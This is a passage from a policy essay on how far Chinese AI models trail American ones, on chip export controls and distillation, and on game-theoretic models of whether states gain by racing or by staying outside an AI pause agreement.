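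| Source of the estimate | What it rests on | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Index of many tests, 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average |
| CAISI | Government tests of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek | The company's own results for the same model | About 2 |
| CAISI | Government tests of GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
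| AI Futures Project | Expert judgement | 4 to 8 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread in estimates. DeepSeek selected the tests in its own report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included some tests that no developer had seen. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern for models that anyone can download, putting them four to six months behind the best closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A developer can deliberately train a model for a public test, or the questions may be in the training data by accident. Leech, in *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, raises the possibility that Chinese models also perform worse on unfamiliar tasks in general.

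The lead also varies by skill. Kimi K3 did far worse on the cyberattack tests run by the British and American testing bodies than it did at building web pages. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the strongest American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Moonshot had published results on 35 tests, but scaling01 notes that none of them covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. The Artificial Analysis index gives heavy weight to short coding problems and to agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools, and Chinese developers do well on both.

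All these methods compare models by release date, so they miss models that the laboratories have not released. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their best models in July, and adds that Chinese companies do less safety testing before a release, which could make the American lead look another month shorter than it is.

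Some of the most quoted figures are percentages. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent. Converting these figures to months requires knowing how fast scores rise, and scores near the top of a scale tend to rise slowly. The percentage gap can therefore shrink because the tests have become too easy, even if the lead in months has not changed.

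Six months is a reasonable central figure for general capability, though I would not put much weight on the difference between five and seven.

The comparisons in months date from the spring and summer, and American companies have released stronger models since. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on copying take effect.

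### Computing power and export controls

Chinese companies stay this close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. The ratio between the two countries is probably lower, since China also has much bigger companies, such as Alibaba. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025. By Epoch's measure, they did not. The paper also argued that matching American models would matter less than the American advantage in the number and quality of chips. That argument still holds, because a country with more chips can run more experiments and more copies of a finished model.

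Washington uses export controls to preserve this advantage. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the rule took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

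The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, including China (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026, citing CNN). Sellers must check who owns or controls their customers, and they need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to obtain the licences (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

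How much the rule will slow China depends on enforcement. Since 2024, American investigators have been examining Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into chips that may have ended up in China. Permitted sales of H200 chips to China are a separate matter. Chips already in Chinese hands will keep working, so any effect on the lead should build up over months or years.

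### How a follower keeps up

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that anyone planning an American slowdown should ask what the gap would look like during it. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. If the homegrown part is large, Chinese progress would continue at nearly its present speed while American companies stood still.

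There is good evidence that China's own ability to develop AI is substantial. mtslive, in *America First*, points out that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques now central to the design of American models. China also has many strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China, so the failure of one Chinese company would not set China back for long.

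Diffusion is the progress a follower makes by drawing on the leader's work, and its simplest form is through publication. A paper can save a rival months of failed experiments, and even a product release shows competitors which direction is worth trying. Open models reveal more, because anyone can study the weights, adapt them and train them further. Since the best open models are Chinese, this route mostly helps Chinese developers build on one another's work, and they could still use it if American companies paused.

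Distillation is the most disputed route. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions, and the practice is not illegal in itself. However, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for building competing systems.

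Anthropic has published the most detailed accusations. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, collects them. Anthropic accuses four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. Intermediaries called transfer stations pass on requests and hide who sent them. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

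Anthropic attributed 28.8 million of the exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are minimum figures for different periods, but they do not match the companies' relative success, since Moonshot produced the strongest Chinese model of the summer. Either Anthropic missed many exchanges, or the number of copied answers is a poor measure of how much a company gained from them. SCSP also cautions that test scores alone are not enough to distinguish the effects of distillation from those of genuine Chinese engineering.

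On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. How much distillation contributes matters a great deal for how much of its lead the US would lose in a pause, because a follower that relies mainly on copying would slow down once the leader stopped.

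China has also begun to restrict the spread of its own AI technology abroad. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites and apps, and exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, so Chinese AI technology could still spread through open models.

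### What happens if the leader halts

Gan turns the distinction between own research and diffusion into a formula. Suppose the leader stops completely. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it slows down. It draws level after

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d

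months, where ln is the natural logarithm, d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

With a lead of six months, a u of 3.9 and a d of 0.132, diffusion supplies about four-fifths of the follower's progress at the start, and the follower catches up in ln(4.9) / 0.132, or 12 months. The table shows the gap over that year, in units of the progress that each side made in a month before the halt.

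| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Monthly gain from diffusion | Monthly gain from own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

With these inputs, the leader loses about two-fifths of its lead in a three-month pause and about two-thirds in a six-month pause. Part of the loss is temporary. If the leader restarted at its old pace after six months, the gap would widen again to more than five units within a year, because the follower would still depend on the leader for most of its progress. Without diffusion, the follower would narrow the gap by one unit each month of the pause and catch up after six months. The leader would not regain its lead by returning to its old pace, because the follower would be moving just as fast.

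Gan's illustrative inputs include a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan then works out how large diffusion would have to be for both to hold. The formula therefore cannot confirm that the United States could stop for a year. It shows how much China would have to depend on American work for that to be true. If diffusion supplied only half of China's progress, the six-month lead would last a little over eight months.

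Scher and colleagues estimated only about six months for an American pause without China. If the American lead is six months, their estimate matches Gan's result for a follower that copies nothing. It would also fit a shorter lead combined with some diffusion. Reports about distillation suggest that copying does contribute to the follower's progress, so six months looks somewhat pessimistic for a complete halt, but the evidence does not establish twelve months.

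The simple formula also leaves out things that could shorten catch-up time. Chinese engineers can use American models in their own research, and could still do so during a pause. More chips would help China too. In a fuller version of the model, where computing power grows and better AI speeds up research, Gan finds that a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That makes the export controls more important to an American pause than they may seem from the present lead.

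A leader could also slow down without stopping. In Gan's simple model, the follower never overtakes if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in this example is a fifth of the leader's old pace. The lead would still shrink. If the leader moved at half its old pace, the gap would settle at a little over two units, and the follower would need about seven months to catch up if the leader later halted. This would suit a government that wants more time for safety work but is unwilling to risk second place. mtslive describes the same mechanism, expecting a slowdown of American companies to slow open models elsewhere as well.

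### Would a few months be decisive?

All of this matters only if losing a few months is dangerous, and those who think it is usually point to AI's growing role in AI research. In Gan's scenario, which borrows its length from the AI Futures Project, 18 months pass between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up so much that the second half of the distance takes only about the last three months. A follower on the same path six months behind would have covered less than a third of the distance when the leader finished. A six-month gap, which today separates fairly similar chatbots, could then mean a large difference in power.

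Present trends already give a milder version of this. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months, so it nearly triples in six. Some abilities also arrive abruptly. In cyber tests, Kimi K3, which was a few months behind its American rivals in general capability, could not gain full control of a single target, while they gained full control of about half. A state with the stronger model might be able to disable an opponent's systems before the opponent could build anything comparable.

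One argument against the idea that a short lead could bring dominance is that the United States has led China by between four and 14 months since 2023 without gaining dominance. But the models of those years could not have given any country dominance, however long its lead, which weakens the argument. A better objection, which follows from Bauschard's question about military dominance, is that a country has to put its model to use. Military superiority would require building equipment, training forces and getting past an opponent's nuclear deterrent, and little of this could be done in six months unless AI sped it up too.

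A brief lead is also less useful to a country with fewer chips. If China drew level during an American pause, it would have a model as good as the best American one but fewer chips to run it on, and the United States could restart with its larger stock. In Gan's fuller model, a follower that keeps advancing through a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after it restarts. This result depends on the follower's own research running at only about 13 per cent of the leader's pace, and the follower could still use its advantage while it is ahead.

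On present evidence, a lead of a few months in general capability is valuable but probably not decisive. That could change once AI does most AI research, and the leading companies are moving in that direction. A pause would also be most useful for safety at that point. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger in an unrestrained race falls in the last three months before the final milestone. If that is roughly right, a government that waits until the danger is greatest before pausing alone would give up its lead when each month of it matters most.

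## When is a state better off staying outside?

A state that pauses alone may lose its lead, but its rival may not gain by carrying on, because if the rival builds a system that nobody can control, it suffers along with everyone else. An outsider's best choice therefore depends on how much it wants to win, how bad it thinks an accident would be, and what it expects the other side to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is one way to weigh these factors.

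### The two games in dispute

The tables below model two states that each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race towards a very powerful AI. Payoffs are numbers that rank the outcomes for each state. Each cell lists the state's own payoff first and its rival's second.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these payoffs to describe the position they argue against:

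| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it. If this description is right, a state is always better off outside an agreement, unless the agreement changes the payoffs, for instance by punishing outsiders.

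In a trust game, each side likes joint restraint best but fears restraining itself alone. The game is also known as the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this form:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
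| State races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state now does best by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, the state gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Joint restraint and a joint race are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The figures are only illustrative, but in a trust game like this one both sides already want joint restraint, so an agreement mainly has to convince each that the other is keeping to it. This is why Katzke and Futerman put so much weight on verification.

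### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates their model. In the model, several teams compete to build a transformative AI, and each can give up some safety for a better chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. Enmity, a number between 0 and 1, measures how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At 1, the team considers the two equally bad, so it has little reason to be careful.

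Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also compared teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely, because a team that sees a close race has more reason to neglect safety. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager modelled the role of information in races between states. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists their paper among those that show how changing what states know can promote cooperation. Neither the 2024 model nor the earlier one shows whether states should race at all, since the main choice in both is how much to spend on safety during a race.

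*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, quotes two people who make a blunter, political version of the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a party could break out too easily and a state a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. Nuclear deterrence depends on countries being able to build weapons without firing them, he says, but people who fear superintelligence believe that building it is the same as firing it, so a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 per cent.

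### What decides which game it is

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, reduce the question to a comparison between the prize and the danger. Their two countries are equally capable, and exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence first. Each chooses a normal or an accelerated programme. If one accelerates alone, the cautious country's chance of arriving first falls from a half to some smaller number x. Accelerating therefore brings an expected gain of

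gain = (0.5 − x) × (value of arriving first − value of arriving second).

If either country accelerates, the added danger also harms both. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain exceeds this harm and a trust game when it does not. Suppose arriving first is worth 10, arriving second is worth 2, and x is 0.2. The gain is then 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. Both countries accelerate if they put the harm at 1, but can agree on caution if they put it at 4.

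*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* answers Ash with a similar threshold. In this game, holding back means not building the system at all, and winning is as good as losing is bad. A joint halt is stable once the chance of losing control exceeds

value of victory / (value of victory + harm of catastrophe).

Ash's 50 per cent threshold is right only if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. One reader objected that people in power may value victory much more highly than this assumes, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death, and that would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot. The formula shows that restraint can be rational at a modest risk, but not that any particular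 leader sees the stakes this way.

Katzke and Futerman try to avoid that difficulty by starting from their opponents' assumption that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that the greater this advantage is, the more dangerous it is to race for it. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower the state that built it. Such an advantage would probably require very rapid progress, which is when the system would be hardest to control. A rival that saw the advantage coming might attack the data centres first. Even a controlled system would give a few people in the winning country enormous power over their fellow citizens.

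This argument is valid but limited, because the same paper gives an example in which racing is still rational. In it, the United States believes it would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. On these figures, an agreement would change the American decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese system below 10 per cent. The agreement's effect on that chance therefore matters as much as the danger of the technology.

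Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead doubt that being first would let a country dominate the rest, partly because the others could steal the winning model or sabotage the project. Observers in 2025 generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for joint restraint, and the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

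That is strictly correct, but under the revised figures a state has no reason to hold back either, because racing does as well as caution against a cautious rival and better against a racing one. Their case depends on the claim, which is not in the table, that racing makes a rival more likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, because they consider that certainty unrealistic.

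*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust game, and the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes the accumulating risk of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. These models have different starting points, but in all of them a state's view of the danger can change the game.

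### How bad would losing control have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much a state would have to fear a catastrophe before it preferred to pause. Two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it raced, and no such risk if it paused. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. With W = 1 and C = 2, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −2, so the drop from defeat to catastrophe is twice the drop from victory to defeat.

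The model also has an uncertainty parameter, which sets how reliably the more capable side wins. When this parameter is close to zero, the slightest advantage decides the race. Racing raises a state's effective capability by the same amount that it lowers safety, here 0.15.

Take equal rivals, W = 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, which is worth 0.5. Suppose that one state now considers racing while the other pauses. Its chance of winning is

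1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/0.1)) = 0.818.

If it wins, it gets 1 with a probability of 0.85 and loses C with a probability of 0.15. If it loses, it gets nothing, since its cautious rival has won safely. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing if

0.5 ≥ 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

Dividing both sides by 0.818 gives 0.611 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C, so C must be at least 0.239 / 0.15, or 1.59. If C is lower, each state races even if the other pauses, so both race.

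A different threshold applies when the rival is already racing. Pausing would cut the state's own chance of a safe victory from 42.5 to 18.2 per cent, but would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the racing rival would probably win. Pausing is therefore worthwhile only if C is at least 8.86. When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in a trust game, and above 8.86 each pauses whatever the other does.

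The same formulas give the thresholds for other cases:

| Case | Both race if C is below | Between the thresholds | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, W = 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.59 | Either joint outcome is stable | 8.86 |
| Equal rivals, W = 0.7, uncertainty 0.1 | 0.81 | Either joint outcome is stable | 5.91 |
| Equal rivals, W = 1, uncertainty 0.2 | 0.76 | Either joint outcome is stable | 2.16 |
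| Capability gap of 0.2, W = 1, uncertainty 0.1 | 1.35 | The leader pauses and the follower races | 3.56 |

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier, because losing a safe race is less of a disaster. Greater uncertainty also makes it easier, because cutting corners improves the odds of winning by less. The first effect gives some support to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, since it takes less fear to make states hold back when the winner would be less dominant.

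The last case matters most for an agreement between a leader and a follower. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time if both states behave alike, and still wins 62 per cent of the time if it pauses while the follower races. The follower therefore raises its chances from 12 to 38 per cent by racing against a cautious leader instead of matching its caution. If C is 3, for example, the follower does better by staying out, whereas two equal rivals could have kept an agreement. If C is 5, the gap helps instead. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response is to pause too, while equal rivals could still end up in a joint race.

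Some evidence suggests that people behave like the follower in this model. In a laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Players in an experiment have far less at stake than governments, so the result supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

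### What changes if a pause is a real halt

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win. Their "pause" therefore means developing superintelligence slowly and with full precautions, although they describe it as a moratorium. A government that shut down its most advanced projects could not win while the halt lasted.

The thresholds change if pausing means stopping completely, so that nothing gets built when both states halt. Suppose each state values the existing balance of power at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. A state that races alone is now certain to arrive first, so its payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. A joint halt is stable only if C is at least 0.35 / 0.15, or 2.33, instead of 1.59. Halting is never the best choice against a racing rival, however large C is, because the rival would build the system anyway, with the same 15 per cent risk, and the state that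 halted would only give up its chance of victory. Fear of catastrophe alone can therefore no longer make both states stop.

A real halt also requires more trust. If C is 4, a state in the original model should pause if it thinks there is at least a 31 per cent chance that its rival will too. For a real halt, that chance would need to be at least 63 per cent.

All this assumes that only the first superintelligence is dangerous. Suppose instead that both states in a race complete their systems, and each system separately carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 28 per cent, and it falls to 15 per cent if one state halts. Once C exceeds 2.83, halting is the better choice even if the rival keeps racing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* mentions the same possibility in a reply to a reader. The case for halting alone therefore depends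 heavily on whether the first system would prevent or control all later ones. Those who expect a winner to dominate everyone usually assume that it would, and if they are right, a state has less reason to halt alone.

The C required also depends on how much a state values the existing balance. If its rival halts, a state that values the balance at 0.7 needs a C of at least 1 to find a joint halt attractive, while one that values it at 0.3 needs at least 3.67. A follower may think a halt would make the leader's advantage permanent, and so ask for more in return than the leader would.

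The 15 per cent figure has weaker support than the precise thresholds suggest. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. The surveys did not cover how much safer a cautious state would be than a racing one. If racing carried only a 5 per cent risk, the lower threshold for equal rivals in the original model would rise from 1.59 to 2.93. Assuming that a careful developer runs no risk also makes pausing look better than it is.

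States act on what they believe about C, and their beliefs may differ. Suppose that, in the original model, one of two equal rivals puts C at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state would have joined a pause, but its best response to a race is to race. One state with a low estimate of C is therefore enough to prevent an agreement.

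Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost is rising. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley summit. Most of this evidence is from America and Britain, and governments don't always act on public concern. America, for example, refused to sign the Paris statement. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that people in government have their own aims, such as winning the next election, and say they would expect a race between more than two states to leave less room for restraint.

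### When states can respond to each other

In the models so far, each state chooses once. Real governments can watch their rivals and change course, which may remove much of the gain from staying outside.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If racing produces disasters at a low rate, the firms always race. If the rate is high, restraint is an equilibrium and a permanent race is not, at least among the equilibria the paper mainly studies, in which firms respond only to the current state of play. At rates in between, either racing or restraint can persist. In one example, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 on the paper's measure of this rate. The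 firms care only about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In this model, the follower firm continues at full speed until it has drawn level with the leader, which may slow down or stop to let it catch up. Both firms keep pace with safety knowledge only after they are level. If that knowledge is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing. The model would offer little encouragement to an American government that hoped to preserve its lead through an agreement, because the follower accepts limits only after the lead has gone.

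Each firm holds back because the other will start racing again if it discovers cheating. This threat works only if discovery comes soon enough. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a while, a longer delay gives a cheat a bigger lead before its rival reacts. With a constant disaster rate and their example values for profits, safety progress and discounting, restraint can survive a delay about seven times as long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. States that are more afraid of a disaster can therefore tolerate slower detection.

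In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model, a firm that stops first loses from any delay before its rival also stops. If the rival is of a type that never stops, the firm would have done better to keep going. This is compatible with the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information about a rival can increase the danger, because the teams in that older model choose only once, so they can use what they learn to cut corners but not to punish a cheat.

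Abraham and colleagues also extend their game over many rounds. Artificial general intelligence may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary AI. If arrival in any given round is unlikely, these earnings dominate the decision, and caution can last as long as two cautious countries earn more than two accelerating ones. That condition may be hard to meet, since companies currently earn money by releasing better models quickly. As arrival becomes more likely, the earnings matter less and the prize matters more. An agreement that holds while artificial general intelligence seems distant could therefore fail when the technology seems close, unless both sides have also become much more afraid of losing control.

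### When the outsider's gain is real

A state gains most from staying outside when the others halt for long enough that it can catch up or overtake them. By Gan's figures, a three-month American pause would be too short for China to do that, but one of several years could be long enough. The outside state would also need enough chips to use a leading model and enough security to keep others from stealing it.

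A government that considers the danger small also has a real incentive to stay outside, even if it is wrong, because it acts on its own estimate. If it is wrong, staying outside will seem advantageous only until the accident happens. Similarly, a state that expects a decisive advantage from a system it cannot reliably control could win the race and still be worse off than under a joint halt.

A state outside an agreement may also gain by free riding, which means benefiting from other states' restraint without accepting the same limits. If the members make their own models safer, they are less likely to cause an accident that harms the outsider, and the outsider benefits even if it does not race. Free riding is most attractive to a state whose own AI adds little to the danger. China and the United States have less to gain from it, because each could cause the catastrophe that the other's restraint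 is meant to prevent.

The members' response can remove the outsider's advantage. If the members would notice the outsider's progress within weeks and resume their own, the outsider could gain only a short head start, and it would then face a race that it might have avoided. If it depends on copying the members' work, their halt will slow it down too. The members could also threaten sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this deserves study as a deterrent, but they warn that it might lead to war.

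A state gains little or no ground by staying out of testing rules or a warning channel, because these measures let its rivals keep developing AI. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a poor reason to refuse every kind of agreement, though it is a much better reason to refuse a long halt that nobody can check. The decision about a halt depends most on how bad each government believes losing control of AI would be, and no formula can supply that.

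## What do the Chinese and American governments want from an AI agreement?

Neither the Chinese nor the American government has published an estimate of how bad losing control of AI would be, so outsiders have to infer each government's views from what it asks for abroad and what it requires of companies at home. Domestic requirements are better evidence because, unlike speeches, they take time and money from a government's own industry.

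### What China asks for

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the Chinese foreign ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. Chinese leaders have made similar calls since, many of which appear in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework "as soon as possible". The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and China proposed a new cooperation organisation. In a *Special Edition* of its newsletter, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, described the plan's safety proposals as detailed but thought it unclear how China would carry them out.

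The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) began work a year later with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, highlights its offer of 5,000 training places for those countries. The organisation therefore seems to care at least as much about spreading AI as about restraining it.

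President Xi Jinping himself spoke at the 2026 conference, calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "forestall loss of control". He also opposed rule by "one country" in AI, as the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping calls for 'openness', opposes 'one country' rule in AI* (2026) reported. At the White House in September, he said the two countries should make sure AI development is "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts this with Donald Trump's resistance to curbs. Speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before, so Xi was repeating a popular phrase. The phrase commits China to very little, since "human control" could mean anything from an officer approving a missile launch to a ban on AI that improves itself.

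Chinese scholars have been more specific. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects their views from around the time of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and suggests exchanges on testing, joint exercises and a shared vocabulary of risks. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual reporting of accidents but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" rules that America alone had written. She also warns against using safety to justify restrictions on open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. These are not official positions, though Concordia AI thinks they help shape the debate in China.

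Beijing also wants the United States to loosen its export controls on chips. Roytburg lists this among Xi's top requests for the September visit. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that China has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up.

### What China requires at home

The broadest Chinese document on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee known as TC260 has updated every year since 2024. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. The preface to the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that its pace and direction might escape human prediction and control.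 This is close to what American researchers worry about most. But the committee also calls promoting innovation the "first task", and preventing risks the starting point and goal of its work.

The framework is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), calls it a standard that regulators can hold companies to. The interview also describes new red lines on downloading and using open models. China does have binding rules. For example, companies must register public chatbots before launch, but these checks mostly concern the content they produce. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observes that the internet regulator has not hurried to add binding laws since its rules on generative AI, and that much of the academic debate seems to have little influence on policy.

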